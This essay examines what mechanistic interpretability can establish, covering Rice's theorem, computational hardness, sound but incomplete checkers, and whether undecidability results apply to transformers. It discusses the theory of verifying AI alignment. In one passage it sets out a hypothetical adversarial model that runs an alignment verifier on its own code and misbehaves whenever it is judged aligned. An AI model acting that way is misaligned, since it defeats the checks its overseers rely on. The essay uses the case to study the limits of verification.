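# What Interpretability Can and Cannot Establish: Undecidability, Computational Hardness and the Limits of Separating Features

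## What an interpretability claim says and what would establish it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other goal, such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a demanding goal, and results from computability theory, complexity theory and statistics limit how much of this understanding anyone can achieve. Each result applies to only some interpretability claims, so this section sets out the claims first.

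### Networks and their parts

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A researcher with white-box access can read both the weights and the activations. Without that access, a researcher can only give the network inputs and look at its outputs.

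Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and an output y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
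| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody can read a language model with billions of weights this way, so researchers look for smaller pieces. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced circuits in an image classifier, where units that detect lines and rough curves feed units that detect cleaner curves. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a curve at this angle here". Olah and colleagues treated features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any.

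A single unit often responds to more than one feature. One unit in that image classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on/off features stored in a single number, h = f1 − f2. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. Zero is read as neither, which is wrong when both are on. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on one time in ten thousand, so the reading is almost always correct.

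To separate such features, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many or large coefficients. The resulting directions are only candidate features because, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out, one cannot verify whether a direction is genuine or a geometric artefact of the reconstruction without knowing the true features.

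### Three kinds of claim

"This network computes XOR" is a behaviour claim. It concerns a behavioural property, which depends only on the network's output for each input, so a network with entirely different weights could share it. Four runs establish the claim, provided that the inputs are always 0 or 1, but the network can also take other numbers. It outputs 1 for both (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2), because it responds only to the sum of its inputs. A claim about "every input" therefore needs a stated set of inputs, and for most real networks that set is enormous.

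A circuit claim names the parts that produce a behaviour, and the natural way to test it is to remove parts. With h2 fixed at zero, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the last is wrong. With h1 fixed at zero, the output is always 0, so both units are necessary. But if the test set left out (1, 1), h2 would never fire and h1 alone would look like a perfect circuit. Studies of large models run the same risk whenever they test on a chosen set of prompts. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes describing why a model behaves as it does on a specific example from reasoning about the model more broadly.

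A claim about what h1 or h2 stands for is a representation claim. On the four inputs, h2 is positive exactly when both inputs are 1, so "AND" seems a fair label. h1 has two good labels. It could count how many inputs are 1, or it could signal "at least one input is 1" (OR), with the values 1 and 2 both meaning yes. One intervention that might decide between them is to run the network on (0, 1) but overwrite h1 with 2, its value on (1, 1). The output rises from 1 to 2. This favours counting, because under the OR label both values mean yes and the swap should not have changed the output. But if the user treats every positive output as "yes", the answer stays the same, and no swap among the values in the table separates the two labels.

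Trained networks also allow more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its place in the network). They enumerated explanations of a small trained XOR network and found thousands that passed the field's own tests. Some claims about representation are still easy to settle. In the network above, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so no method could tell from the hidden layer which of the two inputs was on.

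Researchers often use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there. But the model might not use that information, since an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it would hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

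In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the overstatement to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

The case for curve detectors shows how strong the evidence can be. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite each unit, and the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures, activity passed from one unit to the next. They read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights, then set weights by hand to implement it and largely reproduced the original units. They conceded that this did not fully exclude rare cases in which the units fire for something else, so the evidence strongly supported the claim that curves make these units fire but did not establish that only curves do.

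### Checking methods and their virtues

A checking method takes a network and a claimed property and returns "yes" or "no", where "yes" certifies that the network has the property. The method is sound if it never certifies a property the network lacks, and complete if it certifies every network that has the property. It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input, for example as the square or cube of that size but not as 2 raised to that size.

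Each of these properties is easy to get on its own. A checker that always answers "no" is very fast, and it is sound because it never certifies a false claim. A checker that always answers "yes" is complete and equally fast. If the number of inputs is finite, trying them all is both sound and complete. This takes four runs for the XOR network. For a network that takes 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images, it takes 2^64 runs, about 18 billion billion, or nearly six centuries at a billion runs a second.

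Another method is ordinary testing, which certifies a network if it gets a thousand random images right. This is fast and passes every good network, but it also passes almost any network that is wrong on only one possible image.

A method that is sound and complete always gives the right answer. If it is also tractable, it solves the problem in polynomial time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses this to derive a trilemma. If no polynomial-time algorithm solves the verification problem, every checker must give up at least one of soundness, completeness and tractability.

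Giving up completeness to keep soundness can also lead to many more mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) quantifies this in a related setting, where a learner has to find the right checker of step-by-step reasoning from a finite list of candidates. A learner that may both accept bad reasoning and reject good reasoning can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a thousand candidates the learner makes at most about ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept bad reasoning can accept only what every remaining candidate accepts. On some lists of a thousand, each wrongful rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the learner can make 999 mistakes before it finds the right checker.

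### What algorithms can decide, and how fast

In computability theory, a "question" is a family of questions. For example, "Is this whole number even?" has one instance for each whole number. It is decidable because one algorithm, checking the last digit, answers every instance correctly. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly.

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. We could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When run on its own text, Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can always be correct. Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every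 non-trivial behavioural property of programs.

An undecidable question may still have one answer that can be confirmed whenever it is true. If a program stops, running it will eventually show that, but running it can't show that it will never stop. *Computability and Complexity*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same asymmetry in logic, where a procedure can eventually list every valid formula but may never show that an invalid one is invalid.

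For decidable questions, the issue is how much computation they take, which computer scientists measure by counting simple operations (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). Suppose 30 guests are to sit at three large tables, and certain pairs have quarrelled and must not share a table. There are 3^30 seating plans, about 206 trillion, but checking a proposed plan is quick because there are only 435 pairs of guests. A plan that works serves as a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates, and *P versus NP problem* gives Sudoku as an example. The class P contains the problems that algorithms can solve, not merely check, in polynomial time. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that P is smaller than NP is often regarded as the most fundamental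 in theoretical computer science.

If the answer is "no" because no seating plan works, there is no obvious short piece of evidence to show the host. The same is true of claims that a network *never* does something. A single bad input refutes such a claim, but it's unclear what short document could confirm it.

To show that a problem is hard, theorists use a reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another. Consider colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Turn each country into a guest, each border into a quarrel and each colour into a table. Any method for seating guests now colours maps. Three-colouring maps is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, so seating guests must be NP-hard as well, and no polynomial-time method exists for either unless P equals NP. (The direction is easy to get backwards. The known hard problem goes *into*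 the new one.)

### One network and a class of networks

The seating problem is easy with two tables instead of three. The host seats one guest, sends everyone that guest has quarrelled with to the other table, and continues in the same way until everyone is seated or two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table. Three tables are also easy if very few guests have quarrelled. NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works for every guest list, unless P equals NP, but it may have little bearing on how hard a particular list is.

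Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete (in NP and NP-hard), but some ReLU networks, such as the XOR network, are easy to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that such results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. They limit the prospect of a general procedure.

Undecidability is even less a property of any one network. For a fixed network and a fixed yes-or-no question, there is a single correct answer, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gets it right. An undecidability theorem does not show that nobody can find out which. But a question about one finite network can still be hard to answer, just as chess has a finite number of positions but far too many to search one by one.

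An interpretability claim can stay unestablished for three reasons. First, there may be no algorithm that settles every question of its kind, as with deciding whether a program stops. Second, there may be an algorithm, but every known one takes too long, as with trying all the images. Third, the evidence may fit several answers, as when h1 could be counting or computing OR. Restricting the class of networks can help with the first two. A faster computer helps only with the second, and usually not by much. When the evidence fits several answers, the researcher needs either a different observation, such as the exact output instead of a yes or no, or an assumption that rules out one of the readings.

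## Rice's theorem and the argument from it to AI

Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns programs that take a number and return a number, which covers every program, because text, images and code can all be written as numbers. A program may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may be partial, meaning that it has no value for those inputs. The partial computable functions are all the functions that programs compute, including those with a value for every input.

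A property of programs is behavioural if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the successor function, which adds 1 to its input. Infinitely many programs compute it, since anyone can pad a program with useless steps. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes this function.

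### The proof

Suppose someone has a checker that reads any program and correctly answers whether it squares its input. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t that does the following with a number n:

1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Return n × n.

If a stops on i, then t always reaches its second step and squares its input. If a runs forever on i, then t never returns anything, so it doesn't square its input. We can therefore find out whether a stops on i by giving the text of t to the checker, without running t, which might take forever. "Yes" means that a stops on i, and "no" means that it doesn't. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

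The same construction works for any non-trivial behavioural property P. Assume that a program which loops forever on every input lacks P. Some other program b has P, because P is non-trivial. Let t run a on i and then run b on n. If a stops, t computes the same function as b and so has P. If a never stops, t computes the same function as the looping program and so lacks P. (If the looping program has P, run the argument on "lacks P" instead. A checker for one is a checker for the other with its answers swapped.)

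The proof also needs a language in which one can write t, which contains an arbitrary program a. Turing-complete languages allow this because they can express any computation that a computer with unlimited time and memory could carry out. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses a general form of Rice's theorem to prove the same result for a class of recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves.

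### The argument about AI

The argument from Rice's theorem to AI rests on the premises that AI models are programs that can compute anything computable, and that "is aligned", or "never outputs X", is a non-trivial behavioural property of such programs. The conclusion is that no method, including interpretability, can verify that a model has the property.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of the argument, about whether an AI system would harm humans. The essay *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) considers a smaller case, whether a language model will ever write a sentence that advocates violence. It imagines a model that simulates an arbitrary program, describes each step in a harmless sentence, and advocates violence if the program halts. Anyone who could tell whether this model ever advocates violence could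 solve the halting problem. The essay concedes that building the model out of an existing language model would take real work, and instead uses a "fairly trivial" one built for the purpose.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues give the fullest statement of the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), which they expanded into a journal article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a perfect "judge" already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. Some programs always give acceptable outputs and others don't, so alignment is a non-trivial property and Rice's theorem applies. They also give a direct argument in the style of the program Contrary. An adversarial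 model runs the supposed verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verifier classifies it as aligned and behaves well if the verifier classifies it as misaligned.

Other writers have applied the argument to interpretability. They argue that if a model can perform any computation, no amount of feature extraction or circuit tracing can guarantee a complete account of what it will do. They are responding to the optimism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could work out what such models are thinking, and that this has changed.

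How hard it is to verify a model's alignment depends on whether its architecture can compute anything computable. According to Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, verifying alignment over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures but NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass activations forward through a fixed number of layers.

The premise that the property concerns only behaviour is easy to accept for "never outputs X". It holds for "is aligned" only if alignment depends entirely on inputs and outputs, as it does for Melo and colleagues' judge. If alignment also depends on why a system acts as it does, two systems with identical outputs could differ in alignment, and Rice's theorem would not directly apply.

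### A proof about one program

Even if both premises hold, it doesn't follow that no method can verify a given model, because undecidability applies to a whole class of programs, not to any one of them. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes the same caveat about Rice's theorem.

The program "return n × n" obviously squares its input. But a short program can also be as hard to understand as a famous problem in mathematics, and people can still come to understand it. Take the program t from the proof, and let a be a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers x, y and z and a whole-number exponent k above 2 with x^k + y^k = z^k. The search stops only if it finds one, so t squares its input if and only if Fermat was wrong. Nobody knew whether he was for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem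 in work published in 1995. His proof shows that the search never ends, so t does not square its input.

A defender of the argument could reply that a proof about one model is not what developers need. They need a procedure that they can apply to whatever comes out of training. This is a reasonable thing to want, but the models that come out of training are a much smaller class than all programs. The proof of Rice's theorem works because the class contains t for every choice of a and i, and nothing in the theorem shows that training produces such programs. (Nor does it show that trained models are easy to check. That needs other arguments.)

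*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* derives a related limit on proofs from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some programs are safe but the system cannot prove it. If the system proves only true statements, this also follows from Rice's theorem. Suppose the system could prove the safety of every program that never outputs X. Then we could decide whether any given program is safe by alternating between searching through all possible proofs of its safety and running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. We would eventually find either a proof or an output of X, but Rice's theorem rules out any such decision procedure. So some safe programs have no proof of safety in that system. They may have one in a stronger system, and the result gives no reason to think that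 any particular trained network is among them.

### Checkers that can decline to answer

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs, but it allows sound checkers that are incomplete, and software engineers use these routinely. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes abstract interpretation, a general way to design such checkers that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. The checker replaces exact values with a rougher description, such as an interval, and updates it step by step so that it always includes every value that could occur.

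For example, suppose that both inputs to the XOR network can be anything between 0 and 1. Then h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 lies between 0 and 1. It follows that h1 − 2·h2 lies between −2 and 2, which certifies that the output lies between 0 and 2. Its actual maximum is 1, but the intervals are too rough to establish that because they don't account for h2 being at its largest whenever h1 is.

A cleverer checker would handle this case, but every sound checker for programs in general must miss a lot. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, prove this using the example of a checker that certifies programs that output 0 for at least one input. Their result follows from another relative of Contrary:

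1. Write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do this.)
2. If the checker certifies the program, the program returns 1 for every input.
3. If the checker does not certify it, the program returns 0 for every input.

A sound checker can't certify this program, because the program would then always return 1 and lack the property. The program therefore always returns 0, so it has the property even though the checker doesn't certify it. The same argument works if we replace the function that always returns 0 with any other function that has the property, so for every such function, some program computes it correctly but fails the check. Baldan and colleagues conclude that when a sound checker doesn't certify a program, we learn nothing certain about what the program computes.

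However, other programs that compute the same function may pass. Type systems, which are sets of rules that stop a program from, for example, adding a number to a word, are practical for this reason. A type checker rejects any program whose text breaks the rules, even if it would have run without error, and the programmer then rewrites the code until it passes. A programmer can also attach a proof of correctness to the code, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. These methods work because the programmer is trying to satisfy the checker, whereas neural networks aren't ordinarily trained to satisfy one.

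### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability result is about arbitrary models. They think developers should instead build AI systems from a finite set of parts that provably have a desired property, and combine those parts only through operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that have the property by construction.

Their simplest example of such a property is halting. Each layer of a feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle use the judge to check the network on all 2^L of them. Alignment is then decidable but, as they say, not tractable.

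An easier option is to put the judge inside the system and return a harmless dummy output whenever the judge rejects the model's output. If the model always halts, every output of this system provably passes the judge, and nobody has to understand the model. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Loops are where the trouble comes back. A language model writes until it produces a special symbol that ends the text, and nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers cap the length. But an agent calls the model over and over, and that outer loop might never end, in which case the judge may never get a final output to look at. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit on the order of 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000,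 and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study one by one. (A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need two weeks for 2^80 of them.)

They also write that once halting is decidable, other non-trivial properties become decidable too. This is true if there is a fixed limit on steps, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to try. But without such a limit, a guarantee that a program always halts is not enough. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs program a on input i for n steps, and outputs X if a has stopped by then and "fine" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs X for some n if and only if a stops on i. So no algorithm can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they ever output X.

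Melo and colleagues also suggest making a system halt by giving it a utility function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any possible reward. This seems much weaker than a counter, because the penalty stops the system only if the system actually pursues that utility function. Designers would still need to verify that a trained system pursues the goal they specified, which was the original problem.

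*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that one can check any single finite system. It argues, however, that a system able to modify itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might take, and that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can settle such questions for all finite structures. This argument has force if the system can keep growing without limit. If its memory is capped, it has only finitely many configurations, and the obstacle is the time needed to check them.

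In the journal version, Melo and colleagues recommend designing architectures with built-in guarantees rather than relying solely on mechanistic interpretability to understand models after training. There may be good reasons for this, but Rice's theorem isn't one of them for ordinary feedforward networks. By their own argument, those networks already halt and have decidable properties without being designed for it.

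### Properties of the code itself

Another reason many interpretability claims fall outside Rice's theorem is that they aren't about behaviour. Another network could compute XOR without containing any unit like h2, so having a unit that computes AND is not a behavioural property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* acknowledges that structural properties, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, are decidable and not covered by the theorem, but replies that safety is about what a system does. That is a fair reply about safety, but it leaves open how much anyone can establish about mechanisms.

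Some questions about a program's internals are also undecidable. Melo and colleagues list "does this AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions that Rice's theorem covers. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this one, since two programs can compute the same function while only one of them passes through the state. But the method used in the proof still shows that the question is undecidable. Suppose a program runs a on i just before its line 40. It reaches line 40 if and only if a stops on i, so a general method for deciding whether programs reach line 40 would solve the halting problem.

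Asperti (2008) observed in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* that the proofs of Rice's theorem and its relatives establish more than the theorems state. In the proof above, if a stops on i, then t computes the same function as b and takes about as long, because running a on i adds the same delay for every n. The proof therefore also applies to properties that depend on both the function and roughly how fast the program computes it. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time, and Asperti shows that no procedure can even confirm every case where it does.

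Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, relaxed the requirement that a property be behavioural. According to Baldan and colleagues, they showed that a set of programs is undecidable if it contains every program that computes some function and no program that computes some other function. For example, no algorithm can accept every program that squares its input and reject every program that always loops forever, regardless of how it classifies other programs.

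Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, looked for general conditions under which Rice's theorem extends to a program's internals. Their main version requires an automatic way to combine programs and fix some of their inputs without changing the property in question. It also requires an interpreter, a single program that can run any other program, that preserves the property of the program it runs. Rough running time meets both conditions on suitable machines, so it is undecidable whether a program sorts a list of n items in time proportional to n log n. The number of different variables a program uses during a run does not meet them, so their version doesn't apply to it, though another argument might still show that questions about it are undecidable.

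A variant of their theorem replaces the interpreter with a condition about branching. It covers relations between variables at a chosen point in a program, such as 2x − 3y = 1. Whether such a relation holds is undecidable even in a language that can only set a variable to zero, copy it, add one to it and test for equality.

This last result comes closest to what interpretability researchers want to know. "Whenever the program gets to this line, x equals the number of open brackets" is a relation between variables, and it is also a claim about what x represents. No algorithm can check every claim of this kind about every program. A claim that a direction in layer 12 stands for French text is harder to fit into the framework. An interpreter could run the network and produce the same outputs while storing the numbers in a different arrangement, so it is not obvious that the property would still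 hold. If the claim is only about the activations on one sentence, a researcher can check it by running the network and inspecting them.

All these extensions assume a Turing-complete language, as Rice's theorem does. They apply to a class of language models only if some model in the class, or the system built around it, can serve as t for every program a.

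## Whether undecidability applies to transformers

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Extra numbers called positional encodings mark each token's position. In every layer, a step called attention gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and a small feedforward network processes the result. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The context window is the stretch of text that can affect the next token.

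A single pass through a transformer's layers always ends. Repeated passes might make the transformer universal, because it can write intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and read them later, as a computer does with its memory. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers that generate text in this way are Turing-complete. Zhou and Lu recount in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) that the earliest proofs needed numbers whose precision grows with the input and a window that holds the entire history, but no real model has either.

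### A window that works as a queue

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each taking a fixed number of bits, can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, provided that its window is long enough. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory.)

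They also worked out how long the window must be. Let s(n) be the memory available for an input of n symbols, where s(n) is at least n. With a window of length proportional to s(n), such transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). Half of the proof is that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens and using a similar amount of working space.

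For the other half, Li and Wang used the Post machine, a Turing-complete machine whose memory is a queue. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. A context window works the same way, since each new token pushes out the oldest. Suppose the window holds 0, 1, 1 and the task is to flip every bit. The oldest token is 0, so the model writes 1, and the window becomes 1, 1, 1. The oldest token is now 1, so the model writes 0, which gives 1, 1, 0. One more step gives 1, 0, 0, and every bit has been flipped. To leave a symbol unchanged, the model copies it to the back.

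Li and Wang's transformer simulates a Turing machine with one layer. Attention fetches the symbol in the oldest token, the newest token records the machine's current state, and the feedforward network looks up the rule for that symbol and state. The method is slow because a program that uses a million memory cells may need about a million tokens per step. Li and Wang's follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), gives a method that needs far fewer tokens per step.

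Attention can find the oldest token only because that token's positional encoding differs from the others. In a longer window, a different position needs the distinct encoding, so Li and Wang change the encoding by a formula and leave the weights alone. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the result is a family of transformers, one for each window length. They compare it to electronic circuits, which each have a fixed number of input wires. Having a suitable circuit for every input length doesn't make any one circuit universal. They find the same gap in most published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete.

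Transformers are not Turing complete if nothing about them may change with the length of the input. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. In a sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each extra term changes the answer. With limited precision, the positional encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model eventually can no longer determine how many terms there are.

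If the context window can grow, undecidability can apply to a single transformer across all its prompts, as well as to a class of models. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one transformer of finite size that computes any computable function if the prompt contains the right program, although its calculations need more bits as the input and running time grow. No algorithm could decide, for every prompt, whether this model ever writes X. This result does not apply to real models, because their windows and precision are limited.

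### Whether any input makes a transformer accept

Undecidability can arise even without Turing-completeness. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, which read a text once and return a verdict, such as "accept" or "reject". They asked whether, for a given encoder, there is any text that it accepts. Many practical questions contain this one. To verify that a filter never accepts a message containing certain words, for example, one has to find out whether any accepted message contains them. They proved five theorems:

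| Encoders | Texts | Is there a text that the encoder accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, with exact arithmetic and position numbers that grow without limit | Any length | Undecidable |
| The same, but with precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length | Any length | Undecidable |
| Any class of encoders that run in polynomial time | At most n tokens | Decidable; if the class includes the idealised encoders, NP-complete with n in tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete with n in binary |
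| Fixed-width arithmetic and positional encodings that repeat periodically | Any length | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary positional embeddings | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The proof of undecidability uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle specifies a finite set of tiles, which tiles may be neighbours, a first tile and a last tile. The player must fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and may choose the number of rows. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, because each row can record a program's memory after one more step, and the last tile can mean that the program has stopped.

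Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a single line of tiles and build an encoder that accepts a line if and only if that line solves the puzzle. The encoder computes each tile's row and column from its position in the line. For a tile in row r, the tile below it is always r places later, so attention can fetch that tile and the feedforward network can check whether the two match. The encoder therefore accepts at least one text if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

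The text contains the program's entire run, and this encoder only checks it, so the question is undecidable even though encoders always halt. Limiting encoders to logarithmic precision doesn't make the question decidable, because the proof uses only numbers that grow polynomially with the length of the text. About 20 bits are enough to number a million positions, and each further bit doubles the range.

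NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Each "yes" answer has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Provably, no polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas for NP-hard problems this is true only if P and NP are different.

The two results for texts of at most n tokens describe the same computation but differ in how n is written. Theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description. Writing a limit of a million tokens takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so a text of that length is about as long as the tally description and exponentially longer than the binary one.

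Real computers use fixed-width arithmetic, which gives every number the same fixed number of bits. An encoder using it can distinguish only a limited number of cases, so a very long text must contain stretches that don't affect whether the encoder accepts it. Sälzer and colleagues show that one can cut these stretches out in multiples of the positional period, so that the remaining tokens keep their encodings. Therefore, if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and a search for an accepted text can stop at that length.

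They could not prove that the periodic case is also NEXPTIME-hard. Their hard puzzles require an encoder that rejects texts beyond a certain length. With repeating positions, the period would have to be as long as the text, which would make the encoder exponentially large. Arbitrary positional embeddings avoid this problem.

Their undecidability and hardness proofs rely on "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax, which spreads weight over every position. Later work has extended undecidability to simpler and more realistic attention, though still without a fixed limit on precision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for a very simple transformer with no positional encodings. The proof uses another undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Such a transformer can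 check whether the numbers of a's and b's in a text satisfy an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1. A text with three a's and two b's passes, since 9 − 8 = 1. Some text passes the check if and only if the equation has a solution.

With fixed precision the question becomes decidable, but it can be even harder than the results of Sälzer and colleagues suggest. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, such as the most recent earlier token that matches it. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. The difficulty arises because small transformers can implement enormous counters. A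 transformer whose size is polynomial in n can have a shortest accepted text of at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which for n = 10 is more than 10^308.

Similar results hold for state space models, an alternative to transformers. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that satisfiability is undecidable for these models in general, but decidable under two restrictions that come from practice.

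### A model with a thousand-token window

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens. There are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, different texts that could fill the window. If the model always picks the most probable token, the contents of the window determine the next token and therefore the next contents of the window.

One could find out whether the model ever writes X after a given prompt by running it and recording every window. After at most about 10^5000 steps, the model has either stopped or returned to an earlier window, from which point it repeats itself forever. If the model picks tokens at random, each window has several possible successors, and an algorithm can determine whether any path leads to X. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, so whether any prompt makes the model write X is also decidable.

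(Some models store results from earlier tokens, so information can travel further than the window. Zhou and Lu calculate that with L layers and a window of w tokens, it can reach back over L(w − 1) + 1 positions. For 50 layers and a window of 1,000, that is 49,951, which is still finite.)

Nobody could carry out such a search. A computer checking 10^18 windows a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 by now.

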